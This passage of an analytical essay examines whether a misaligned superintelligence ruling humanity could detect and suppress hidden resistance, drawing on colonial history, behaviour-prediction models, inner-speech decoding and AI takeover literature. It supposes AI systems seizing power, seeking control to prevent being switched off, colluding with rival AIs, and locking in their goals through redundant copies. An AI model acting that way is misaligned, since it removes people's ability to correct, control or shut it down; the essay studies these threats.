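|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
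| Nothing (language model only) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age, sex and income | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than 14 demographic facts did. They did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who scored high also scored high, but 0.20 is still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. If a ruler used a prediction this weak to pick out the most rebellious tenth of a population, about 17 percent of those picked would really belong to that tenth, compared with 10 percent if he picked at random. (This assumes that rebelliousness and the predictions both follow a bell curve.)

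The twins also tended to give answers stereotypical of a person's age, sex or politics. An overseer that relied on them would make the same mistake as the colonial officials who wrote a tribe beside a man's name and expected him to behave accordingly.

Stronger language models have come out since, and a twin built from years of recorded conversation might do much better than one built from a few hours of survey answers, but nobody has yet shown this. The experts whom Peng and colleagues asked to forecast the twins' performance mostly got it wrong, which is some reason to distrust confident guesses in either direction.

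### Predicting the next choice

Machines have done better at predicting choices in laboratory tasks. In *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They described every experiment in plain English and trained Meta's Llama language model to predict what people chose.

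The researchers trained the model, also called Centaur, on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They gave it each person's earlier choices in a task before it predicted the next one. It beat the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks in all but one experiment. The published scores imply that Centaur assigned a geometric average probability of about 64 percent to the choices people actually made, compared with about 57 percent for the specialised models. It still worked when the story behind a game changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a game had three options instead of two.

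*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that the Centaur model appears to predict some participants' decisions well, but questions whether this shows that it works like a human mind. That question could matter even to an overseer who only wants accurate predictions, because a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons is more likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions, such as life under a superintelligence.

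Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also helped predict how long people took to make it. This is more relevant to foot-dragging, because a ruler who knew how long a job should take a particular worker could notice when she took longer. A worker who had been slow since her first day would be harder to catch, because her slowness would look normal for her.

### Averages and individuals

A ruler can often manage by predicting how a group will behave, without knowing which members will resist. French recruiters in West Africa didn't know which men would stay away from the draft, but they listed so many that it hardly mattered. Likewise, an overseer that expected a tenth of every harvest to disappear could raise its demand by a ninth and still collect what it wanted, though the farmers who hid nothing would have to make up for those who did.

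Group predictions can be easier because individual quirks tend to cancel out. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play some games by itself, it reproduced the mixture of strategies found among human players. In one game, for example, some simulated players planned ahead and others repeated whatever had been rewarded. This predicts the mix of strategies in a population, but not which strategy any one person will use.

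Averaging over more people doesn't cancel out errors that all the predictions share. The digital twins' average answers missed the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, and Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten randomly chosen people would have worked roughly as well. For a ruler, that would hold only if the ten people dared to answer honestly.

### One plotter in 100,000

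Predicting rare behaviour is hard even with a very good test. Suppose one person in 100,000 is plotting against the overseer, or 82,000 people in a world of 8.2 billion. The overseer's test flags 99 percent of plotters (its sensitivity) and clears 99.9 percent of everyone else (its specificity).

1. The test flags 99 percent of the 82,000 plotters, which is about 81,000 people. It misses 820.
2. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 8.2 billion, which is about 8.2 million people.
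3. So only about one flagged person in 100 is a plotter.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) use a similar example in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* to argue that no amount of computing power can solve the problem. They imagine a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It catches most of the ten but also flags thousands of innocent people. The authorities can ignore the alerts or use scarce resources to investigate them. If they make the test stricter to reduce false alarms, they will miss more real opponents.

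Anastasopoulos and Lian's arithmetic is right, but the result depends on how accurate the test is, and a second test can change it a great deal. If the overseer retests everyone it flagged, using an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's, the false alarms fall from 8.2 million to about 8,200. About 80,000 plotters remain on the list, so nine out of ten people on it are now plotters.

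The two tests may not make independent mistakes, though. Any test that uses reading history could flag a novelist who reads about explosives for a thriller. Suppose one in ten of the people wrongly flagged by the first test have something like this in their records that causes the second test to flag them too.

| | Plotters flagged | Plotters missed | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 81,180 | 820 | 8.2 million |
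| Two independent tests | 80,368 | 1,632 | 8,200 |
| Two tests that share a tenth of their false alarms | 80,368 | 1,632 | 827,000 |

With that much overlap, only about one person in eleven on the final list would be a plotter. The overseer would need a second test based on different evidence, such as a search of the novelist's house.

If a test were repeated daily and its errors were independent from one day to the next, it would flag about 31 percent of innocent people at least once in a year. If the errors were not independent, it would flag the same people repeatedly.

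How much false alarms matter depends on the ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to cause a backlash, because people learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned some bank depositors' health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian think that abuses like this added to the anger behind the protests of late 2022. But an overseer that had no use for the 8.2 million people and nothing to fear from their relatives might lock them all up, since they are only a thousandth of the population.

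### When nearly everyone resists a little

Most people in the colonial cases worked slowly or hid some of the crop rather than plotting anything, and in places such as Kedah nearly everyone did this. Resistance this common reverses the problem, because few accusations are then false. If 80 percent of people hold something back and the overseer uses a test with the same accuracy, it flags about 6.5 billion people correctly and only 1.6 million wrongly, so fewer than one accusation in 3,000 is false.

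A farmer could no longer hope to pass off his stones as an accident, because the overseer would rightly suspect almost everyone. But a list of suspects that included most of humanity would not help it much in deciding whom to punish. The overseer could rank people by how much they withheld, punish a few as an example, or let small evasions go. Better prediction would not determine which it should do, because that depends on what it wants from people.

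The people who resist in small ways may also be the ones who would revolt. Someone who grumbles and works slowly might join a revolt if she thought others would, and she may not know this about herself. A test for plotters that flagged every grumbler would flag billions of people, but one that ignored grumblers could miss the start of a revolt.

### Chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that prediction has limits no amount of intelligence could remove. They base this on chaos theory, because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on the usual climate.

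Better measurement extends forecasts surprisingly little. If the error in a forecast doubles every hour, making the first measurement 1,000 times more precise adds only about ten hours of useful forecasting, and making it a million times more precise adds about twenty. Quantum physics also limits how precise any measurement can be.

Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions but not in others. Nobody knows whether atomic-scale uncertainty in the brain grows enough to change what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, even a superintelligence would have trouble manipulating a person precisely over a long period.

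They concede that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. A forecaster can predict that Kedah's wet season will bring more rain than its dry season, but not whether it will rain there on a given afternoon next year. In harder cases, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

Chaos would probably protect resisters less than this suggests. In the discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that a capable AI asked to solve problems would come up with plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. The commenter meant a helpful AI that only answers questions, but a hostile one could do the same. It could also keep updating its predictions, as weather forecasters do, so that it never had to look more than a few hours ahead. It would rarely need to know exactly when a farmer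 would pick up a stone. An official who knew that nearly all of a farmer's neighbours cheated on the tithe could have predicted that the farmer would cheat too, without any model of his brain.

### People who learn how the model works

People, unlike the weather, can change in response to a forecast. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. When the authorities start to look for certain words or journeys, people find out and avoid them by inventing new slang or leaving their phones at home. The model, trained on last month's behaviour, is then out of date, so the authorities have to retrain it, and people change again.

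This argument is fairly strong against a government bureaucracy, which Anastasopoulos and Lian think struggles to keep up. It is weaker against a superintelligence that could update its model every minute. People learn which signals are dangerous by noticing who gets into trouble, and an overseer could make this harder by waiting before acting or giving false reasons. New habits can also be informative. The police in Xinjiang already treated people as suspicious for avoiding their neighbours or the front door.

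People could try to make themselves unpredictable. Suppose a worker secretly rolls a die each morning and works slowly whenever it shows a six. However intelligent the overseer is, it can't predict which days will be slow unless it can predict or see the die. But after 600 days it would have a record of about 100 slow ones with no illness or bad weather to explain them, so it could still notice the habit.

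A far more capable observer could also run experiments instead of waiting for people to reveal themselves. It could leave a storehouse unlocked to see who took something, or visit a random half of the villages and compare their harvests with those of the rest. It could tell one woman a harmless false rumour and watch where it turned up, which would show whom she trusted. Repeating this many times would map much of the network through which a hidden transcript travels. These examples are hypothetical, but rulers have tried cruder versions.

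Colonel Lloyd, the Maryland planter, more or less ran such an experiment when he got an honest answer from a slave who didn't recognize him. But slaves learned from experiences like this to be careful with strangers, so slaveholders could find out very little by asking similar questions later. A superintelligence could design tests that didn't look like tests. If people came to suspect that any unlocked door might be a test, though, they would leave every door alone, and the overseer would keep its grain but learn little about what they wanted.

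Anastasopoulos and Lian call this effect the "panopticon bluff," in which people obey because a state might be watching them, even when it isn't. They think the bluff stops working once people see the system make mistakes, and they cite Iranian women who kept breaking the dress code in front of cameras installed to catch them. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer visible mistakes, and it might actually be watching.

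### What frightened people leave out

A model of what people think has to learn from what they say and do. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, explains that people who fear punishment censor themselves, which limits what an AI system can learn from. Officials had a similar problem with the pictures of Xi Jinping in Uyghur homes. Almost everyone had one, so the pictures were almost useless for identifying who was loyal.

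The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this idea on Chinese censorship. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. Training on more censored data barely improved the AI's accuracy, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese-language Twitter users improved it significantly. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* also reports that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially in political crises, when a government would most need to know what people thought.

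*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) argues that data from democracies can help authoritarian governments repress people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) accepts that foreign posts might improve censorship software but considers them only a partial remedy.

A superintelligence would start with a great deal of such data, because people have been writing fairly freely on the internet for decades. But if it ruled the whole world, no free country would be left to supply more. The old data would still show what people resent in general, but it would become a worse guide to people who had never lived under any other rule.

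The overseer could solve this by letting a few thousand people say whatever they liked without punishment, and using their conversations to interpret everyone else's silence. Those people would have what seemed to them a hidden space, but the overseer would be listening, and would allow it only because it was useful. Governments already do something similar on a small scale. Farrell notes that authoritarian rulers run private opinion polls and petition systems to find out what the public thinks.

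An overseer could also rely on evidence that fear doesn't distort, such as the weight of a sack of rice, which doesn't depend on how loyal its owner claims to be. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched Chinese government contracts for facial-recognition AI with records of local unrest since the early 2010s. Places that had unrest bought more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest. Facial recognition can show who was at a protest without inferring what they thought. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves distinguish identifying a known suspect from predicting which of millions of ordinary people will become a threat, and they consider identification far more reliable.

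Human governments also get bad data from their own staff. A Chinese official who wants to seem competent may underreport incidents, much as headmen in Njombe listed living taxpayers as dead. An overseer that read its sensors directly would mostly avoid this problem.

### Reading inner speech

An overseer that could read thoughts would not have to infer them. The nearest existing technology is the speech brain-computer interface, which helps people who can't speak because of paralysis. Surgeons implant small grids of electrodes in the brain, and software turns their signals into words when the person tries to talk.

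*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of four people with these implants, which tested whether the signals also revealed inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. Three of them imagined saying sentences shown on a screen, drawn from a vocabulary of 50 words, and the software got between 14 and 33 percent of the words wrong. Two of the three then tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate was between 26 and 54 percent.

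Those participants were trying to be understood, but the researchers also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. One woman had to remember a sequence of three arrows and then move a joystick to match. The software could partly work out the arrows from her brain activity, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. It failed when she had to copy a drawing of lines, which people tend to remember as a picture. Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the software decoded rose as they went on.

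When the researchers asked people to think freely, for instance about a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. They did not publish these phrases because they couldn't tell whether anyone had actually thought them.

Even this needed a great deal of equipment and help. Each participant had four or six grids of 64 electrodes in the brain and a cable attached to a connector that came through the skin. Surgeons planned the grids' positions from individual brain scans, and the software had to learn each person's signals from many recorded sentences. Accuracy also varies a lot between people. In the 2024 study *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, two people with implants silently said one of eight words. The software recognised 79 percent of one person's words but only 23 percent of the other's,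 compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

Resisters could refuse to help train the software, but this might not protect them for long. Kunz and colleagues found that software trained only on attempts to speak aloud could decode inner speech better than chance. Hearing a word also produces brain activity similar to that of silently saying it, so a captor might be able to train the software by playing words to an uncooperative prisoner. This is only an inference from the study's results, and nobody appears to have tried it.

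The researchers also built safeguards, including one that made the system decode inner speech only after the user silently said a keyword. The system recognised the keyword correctly 98.75 percent of the time. This can keep a patient's private thoughts from appearing on a screen by accident, but it would not protect anyone whose overseer controlled the device.

A superintelligence might invent a way to read brains without surgery, but no evidence yet shows how well that could work. People may also do much of their thinking without words. Some resisters have no clear intention for a machine to detect. A woman who weeds slowly because she is tired and because she hates the crop may not know how much of her slowness is deliberate.

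## Would a superintelligent overseer close every hidden space?

The argument that a superintelligent overseer would leave people nowhere to hide goes like this:

1. Hidden spaces existed because rulers could not observe them, could not interpret what they observed, or would not pay to punish what they found.
2. A superintelligence could observe people, interpret what they did and punish them, all cheaply.
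3. So under a superintelligent overseer, the hidden spaces would close.

This argument is a reconstruction, because people who write about AI takeover mostly ask whether humans would lose control of their future, and rarely whether someone could still hide a sack of rice or mock the ruler in the kitchen.

### What the argument leaves out

Step 1 is incomplete, because colonial subjects had other protections. Mozambicans in Nyasaland were safe because a different government ruled there. Taxpayers in Njombe could bribe a headman because their rulers depended on headmen. Cotton growers in Gaza boycotted the crop openly and won higher prices because the state wanted their cotton. An overseer that ruled the whole world would leave no border to cross, and one that used machines would have no headmen to bribe. Adding these protections to the list, except for the Gaza growers' leverage, therefore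 makes it look more likely that an overseer would close every hidden space.

Step 2 is more plausible for observing people than for interpreting what they do. At 2026 prices, language models could read transcripts of everything people say for a few billion dollars a year, although the microphones would cost far more. The overseer could easily punish people who depend on it for money, food or transport. Machines still predict individuals poorly, but an overseer that punished everyone who missed a quota, as the government of Niassa did, wouldn't need to know why.

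Even if step 2 is entirely true, step 3 doesn't follow. The argument also needs the overseer to want to close the hidden spaces.

Suppose a farmer hides some rice, and letting him get away with it would cost the ruler $20, including whatever the neighbours would hide if they saw him succeed. If catching and punishing him would cost $500, a sensible ruler lets it go. If machines cut that cost to $1, the same ruler acts. A ruler with no use for rice would let it go even at $1, but if enforcement were nearly free, a ruler would ignore only acts that mattered very little.

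### Four kinds of overseer

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates an AI system's power to get things done from its power over people. A system that invents a better way of mining becomes more powerful without necessarily taking anything from anyone. Bales says such a system might still seek power over humans to use their labour, or to prevent threats such as humans switching it off or building a competitor.

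An overseer might have other motives as well. The table compares four imaginary overseers, and the sorting is again a reconstruction.

| Overseer | What it wants from people | Hidden acts it has most reason to stop | Hidden acts it could ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | That they stay out of its way | Sabotage, building a rival AI | Gossip, mockery, idleness |
| Extractor | Labour or goods | Foot-dragging, pilfering, flight | Opinions that don't reduce output |
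| Keeper | That they stay alive and safe, by its own standards | Violence, self-harm, concealed illness | Most talk, idleness |
| Persuader | That they believe certain things | Private talk, jokes, what parents secretly teach children | Pilfering, slow work |

How hard life would be under an indifferent overseer depends largely on how strong it is. Bales points out that a weak AI system couldn't control people, while a very strong one would gain little from their labour and have little to fear from their anger. There may be a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, in which a system is strong enough to control people and still has a reason to. An overseer whose abilities grew steadily might pass through this zone, repressing people for a time and then leaving them alone. Bales also allows that the zone may not exist, because any system able to control humanity might already be too strong to need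 to.

The overseer's goals matter too. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system that has to give advice on one trade within the next minute with one that has to make as much money as possible, indefinitely. The first has no reason to monitor what people say at home. The second might suppress even minor interference, since any of it would slightly reduce what the system can earn. It would therefore have a reason to watch everyone, despite being indifferent to them. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will develop goals of this kind.

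People could also keep their privacy but lose nearly everything else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities. An overseer that wanted a valley for solar panels would have no reason to eavesdrop on the families it displaced.

The extractor most resembles a colonial government. It would have reason to stop nearly everything that Scott's farmers did with their rice, but it could ignore what they said about it, as some chiefs in Mozambique ignored the women's mocking songs. It might even leave some privacy on purpose. Output rose in Bernstein's phone factory when he put curtains round the production lines, and an extractor that cared only about output would have done the same. It might also find it cheaper to pay people than to force them.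 Bales notes that nations often benefit from each other's labour through trade because war is costly and risky even for the winner. But an overseer that already controlled everything would run much less risk by using force, so this argument is more reassuring about a contest for power than about what follows it.

Bales doesn't consider a keeper, because he assumes that the AI systems will not care about human flourishing. But a misaligned system could care about a distorted version of it. If its goal were to keep as many people as possible alive and uninjured, it might forbid mountain climbing, alcohol and home births. It would have reason to watch people more closely than an extractor would. An extractor can count sacks at the end of the harvest, but a keeper has to notice when someone is about to hurt himself, which people often do alone in bedrooms and bathrooms.

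Of the four, only the persuader has a direct reason to eliminate the hidden transcript. It could let a farmer keep his rice, but it couldn't ignore the joke he told about it afterwards. Punishing him might not help, because frightened people hide what they think, as Uyghur families did by displaying portraits of Xi Jinping.

Offering people AI companions would be gentler and might work better. Kulveit and colleagues observe that most people can't get unlimited affection, patience and understanding from other humans, and that AI systems can readily supply them. If everyone preferred to confide in an AI companion that the overseer controlled, they would isolate themselves from one another, whereas Scott thought a ruler had to impose that isolation. They would be telling the overseer their grievances, and might never tell anyone who shared them.

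An overseer's motives could overlap or change. It might begin as an extractor while it needed human workers, then become indifferent once it had built enough machines.

### Secrecy without leverage

Colonial subjects usually needed both secrecy and leverage, so the two are easy to confuse. Secrecy protected a woman who worked slowly in a company's cotton fields from a beating. She had leverage because the company needed people like her to grow the cotton, so it lost something when she slowed down. If it had owned machines that weeded and picked for nothing, it would have lost nothing when she worked slowly.

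Secret acts can still help the person who does them. Stolen rice feeds a family whether or not the owner needed it. But foot-dragging is pointless if the overseer has no use for the work, and such an overseer would probably not assign it.

Kulveit and colleagues explain that ordinary people have had influence over governments largely because states needed them for taxes, labour and soldiers. Citing the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this reliance pushed states towards more inclusive and responsive institutions. A government that needed an educated workforce, for example, had a reason to build schools. Dictators also need people, if only to staff the police. A dictator who antagonises his soldiers, or does too much harm to the population they come from, risks their refusing to shoot.

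Some governments already depend less on their people. States that live on oil revenue, known as rentier states, don't need to tax their citizens much, and they can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could have a similar effect on any state by producing the wealth it taxes and replacing its officials, police and soldiers.

Their paper describes a gradual process in which companies and governments adopt AI because it works better than people, with no takeover or plot by the AI systems. A misaligned superintelligence that had already seized power would start roughly where this process ends.

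If AI replaced most human labour, people could lose so much leverage that a work slowdown would achieve almost nothing, even if they hid it perfectly. About 60 percent of the United States' GDP now goes to pay for labour, and Kulveit and colleagues note that this share has been stable for over a century. By a standard approximation in economics, if everyone did 10 percent less work, output would fall by about 6 percent, which no government could overlook. If AI reduced labour's share to 0.1 percent, the same slowdown would reduce output by about one part in 10,000.

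Colonies that wanted land more than labour are a worrying precedent. British settlers in Tasmania wanted pasture for sheep and had little use for Aboriginal workers. When the colony began in 1803, several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island. By the mid-1830s, violence and disease had left only a few hundred. Cattle stations in northern Australia, by contrast, depended on Aboriginal stockmen. When the Gurindji stockmen and their families walked off Wave Hill station in 1966, they turned a strike over pay and conditions into a campaign for land, and the government returned some of it in 1975. Their labour was only part of their leverage, because they also had supporters in the cities and the government needed votes.

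People would have some leverage over three of the four overseers. An extractor needs their work. A keeper needs them to stay alive, so they could threaten a hunger strike, which works in prisons only when the authorities mind if prisoners die. A persuader wants sincere belief, which only they can supply. The indifferent overseer needs nothing, so they could not bargain with it. But an overseer that needs something from people also has a reason to watch them, so one that doesn't bother to watch is probably one they can't influence.

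### Making disobedience impossible

An overseer could also make it impossible for people to disobey, so it would not need to catch and punish them. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar calls this pre-emptive governance. His main example is Horizon, a virtual world run by the technology company Meta. After complaints about groping, Meta surrounded each user's avatar with an invisible boundary. The software no longer let users get close enough to touch strangers, so Meta did not need a rule against it or anyone to enforce one.

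Lazar describes other forms of pre-emption. Designers can create the options they want people to take, and nudge people towards them with prompts that adjust to each person's past behaviour. To show that people can have rulers even where there is nothing to obey, he imagines Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their time online and software shapes every choice in advance. Any attempt to steal fails, and the software doesn't deliver messages that break the designers' rules. Lazar doesn't expect anyone to build this with existing technology or its likely extensions, because no software is perfectly secure.

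In Kedah, pre-emption might have meant a combine harvester that weighed the grain as it came off the field and sent a tenth down a separate chute. The farmer could not have added stones to a sack, because he would not have handed one over. The religious authorities would not have needed to know what he thought about the tithe or whether he meant to cheat. Pre-emption therefore avoids working out what people intend, which is the hardest step for machines.

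Pre-emptive control also takes away what Lazar calls the "accidental virtues" of law. A government that relies on people to obey a law has to tell them what the law says, so they can criticise it. They can also break it, in public if they choose, and invite others to join them. Nobody has to design these benefits, because law can't work without publicity and the possibility of disobedience. Pre-emptive control works just as well when people don't know the rule exists.

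Under pre-emptive control, the deniability that protected Scott's peasants protects the ruler instead. If a message to a friend never arrives, the sender can't tell whether the overseer blocked it or the connection failed. Some of the Uyghur women who met their relatives in an online game already faced this uncertainty when the sound cut out after a religious phrase.

An overseer that carried everyone's messages could also change them. Lazar compares the owners of such systems to Iago, who ruins Othello by controlling what he hears about his wife, and asks us to imagine Iago as the go-between in billions of relationships at once. The persuader would find this especially useful. If it made the messages between two friends slightly colder, they might drift apart without knowing why.

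But pre-emption is much better at stopping people than at making them act. A lock can keep a worker out of the storehouse, but it can't make her weed. Pre-emption is therefore more useful to a keeper that wants to prevent injuries than to an extractor that wants work done. Lazar's examples also come mostly from online platforms, where software controls the whole environment. Physical walls are slow to build, and people climb over them or dig under them. An overseer with enough robots could control the physical world more closely, but it still couldn't block two people who meet in a field from whispering. It would have to keep them from meeting or punish them afterwards.

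### Could people find a gap?

An overseer could keep the same goal for centuries while changing its methods every minute. People might hope to outwit it over time, as prey evolve new ways to escape predators, because an overseer that never changed would eventually meet a trick it couldn't deal with, and one that did change might stop wanting to oppress anyone. This reasoning fails because an overseer can change its methods to counter new tricks without changing its goal.

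Speed is the other difficulty. Human generations take about 25 years, and even a new slang word needs time to spread, whereas software can update in seconds. A slower and much less intelligent species can still survive, as rats have. Farmers began using the poison warfarin against them around 1950, and by 1958 resistant rats had appeared in Scotland. People then developed stronger poisons, but rats survive, partly because they breed fast and partly because nobody will pay to kill every one. They still live in people's cellars, though they have never had any say over what people do. Humans breed far more slowly than rats, so they would have to rely on inventing tricks, and a superintelligence would probably be better at that too.

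There is more hope if several AI systems are rivals. Bales suggests that humans might ally with some systems against the rest if none could defeat all the others. Retaliation would also be easier if people still controlled a few AI systems, even less capable ones. Mozambicans benefited from a kind of rivalry when they crossed into British-ruled Nyasaland. Nyasaland also had taxes, but being able to cross the border gave them a choice of rulers.

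Rival rulers can also cooperate. Bales mentions that AI systems might sign a binding agreement to seize control together and promote each member's goals. They might also agree to return each other's runaways. To form an alliance with an overseer, people need something to offer, and they may no longer have it. If two overseers fought, the people living between them could do much worse than under either one.

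The overseer's own mistakes might also leave gaps. A human bureaucracy makes different mistakes in different places because its clerks have different failings, but a single AI system could make the same mistake everywhere. If its cameras consistently misread some gesture, people anywhere could use it without being caught until the overseer corrected the fault. An undiscovered fault might protect someone by luck, but to plan around it, people would first have to discover it, which is dangerous when a wrong guess brings punishment. They would then have to tell each other about it somewhere the overseer couldn't hear.

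Lazar expects that some hackers will always get round software controls, but he doubts that this would help anyone else much. Most people want to be where everyone else is, and the controls would still work there. A hidden transcript needs a group, so a hacker who is safe only when alone can't create one.

An overseer might also have trouble controlling its own agents. To watch billions of people, it would probably run many copies of itself or build simpler systems, and some of these could develop goals it didn't intend, which is the problem its makers had failed to solve when they built it. A disloyal subsystem might ignore people's offences, much as bribed headmen did. But it would have no particular reason to be kind to people, and they would have little to bribe it with.

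### Could such a regime last for ever?

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that war, resistance and failed succession plans have typically brought totalitarian states down. People living under human tyrannies could therefore hope to outlast them, and the hidden transcript helped them remember that life could be different.

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) whether totalitarian regimes had to be short-lived or whether the world had merely been lucky. His answer, in an extract on Econlib (2005), is that succession matters most. A dictator eventually dies, and his successor may not share his convictions. A totalitarian state could try to raise its future leaders in isolation, but as long as freer countries exist, it has to learn from them or fall dangerously behind. Its potential leaders then see how others live and lose faith in the system.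 Caplan concluded that the greatest dangers were technology that solved the succession problem and a world government with no outside rivals.

A superintelligence that ruled the world wouldn't grow old, and its agents would have no free country to visit. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution run by AGI, meaning AI that can do what humans can do, could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it were powerful enough to defend itself against outside threats. Computers can store a detailed record of those goals and correct errors in it, so the system can check later versions of itself against the original.

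Keeping several copies of the overseer's goals helps protect them from corruption. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, independently of the others. Every year the system compares the copies and restores any that disagree with the majority. It fails only if most of the copies become corrupted in the same year.

| Number of copies | Chance of failure in a year | Chance of at least one failure in a million years |
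|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically certain |
| 3 | About 3 in a million | About 95 percent |
| 5 | About 1 in 100 million | About 1 percent |

These numbers are only an illustration, and they assume that errors are independent. Five identical copies might all misunderstand a new situation in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake. The overseer could also change its goals on purpose, or pursue them in ways that no longer required it to rule over humans. Copying protects the goals from accidental damage, but it doesn't help the overseer's plans succeed.

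Even rare failures become likely over very long periods. A regime with a 1 percent chance of collapsing in each century has only about a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk of collapse must average less than about one in 1.4 million. No human institution has come close to being that stable, so claims about regimes lasting millions of years rest on theory alone.

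80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation, and says it is very uncertain about this. This estimate is of the chance that such a regime will ever arise, so it is little reassurance about how long one would last if a misaligned superintelligence had already taken power.

If a regime did collapse after a thousand years, the hidden transcript might matter a great deal. People who had kept some memory of governing themselves, or at least some trust in each other, would be better placed to use the opportunity. After forty generations under a successful persuader, others might not recognise that they had an opportunity.

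### Is it worse to be seen?

Colonial rulers did a lot of harm out of ignorance. Chiefs in French West Africa had to collect tax for people who didn't exist, and frightened officials in India punished people who had done nothing. A ruler who knew exactly who had food and who had plotted against him could avoid both mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

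Hidden spaces also protect people who hurt others. Like a poacher, a man who beats his wife relies on closed doors and silent neighbours. An overseer that watched every home could stop him the first time he raised his hand, which no human police force can do. Bostrom argues similarly for worldwide surveillance to stop people who might destroy a city. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That weakens his case, though a few may be enough if the weapons become easy to make.

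All these benefits depend on what the ruler does with its knowledge. Land records in Burma helped farmers because farmers could use them to claim lower tax. If only the overseer can consult the records and nobody can appeal its decisions, people benefit only when their interests happen to match its goals. Their interests might sometimes match a keeper's goals, but an extractor that learned of a drought might move its workers to wetter land.

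Some of the losses would remain even if the overseer never hurt anyone. People tell a close friend things they would not tell anyone else, often because they haven't yet decided whether they mean them, and they might hold back if an overseer were listening. Few people mind undressing in front of a cat, but a cat, unlike the overseer, can't understand what it sees or act on it. Bales draws on a philosophical tradition, associated with Philip Pettit, in which someone can dominate others merely by being able to control them, without ever doing so. On this view, a harmless overseer would still dominate the people under it, just as a kind master dominates a slave.

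They would also lose the means to organise. Lazar points out that people who turn up to a protest in person take a risk, and others trust them partly for that reason. An online message is easy to send and gives others much less reason to trust the sender. If the overseer could keep people from gathering, they might all want the same change and never find out that they agreed.

Lazar thinks some power of this kind is necessary, and that software governing how people deal with each other could protect the weak from the strong. But he wants the people subject to this power to authorise it, and to be able to limit and resist it. He argues that societies improve morally because people contest the rules they live under, so even a well-meaning designer who made the right rules permanent would be making a mistake.

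The possibility of disobedience also gives obedience some of its meaning. Someone who could break a law but chooses not to shows at least a minimal acceptance of the government that made it. In Pre-Emptopolis everyone complies, so even a ruler who wanted to know whether people accepted its rule couldn't tell from their behaviour.
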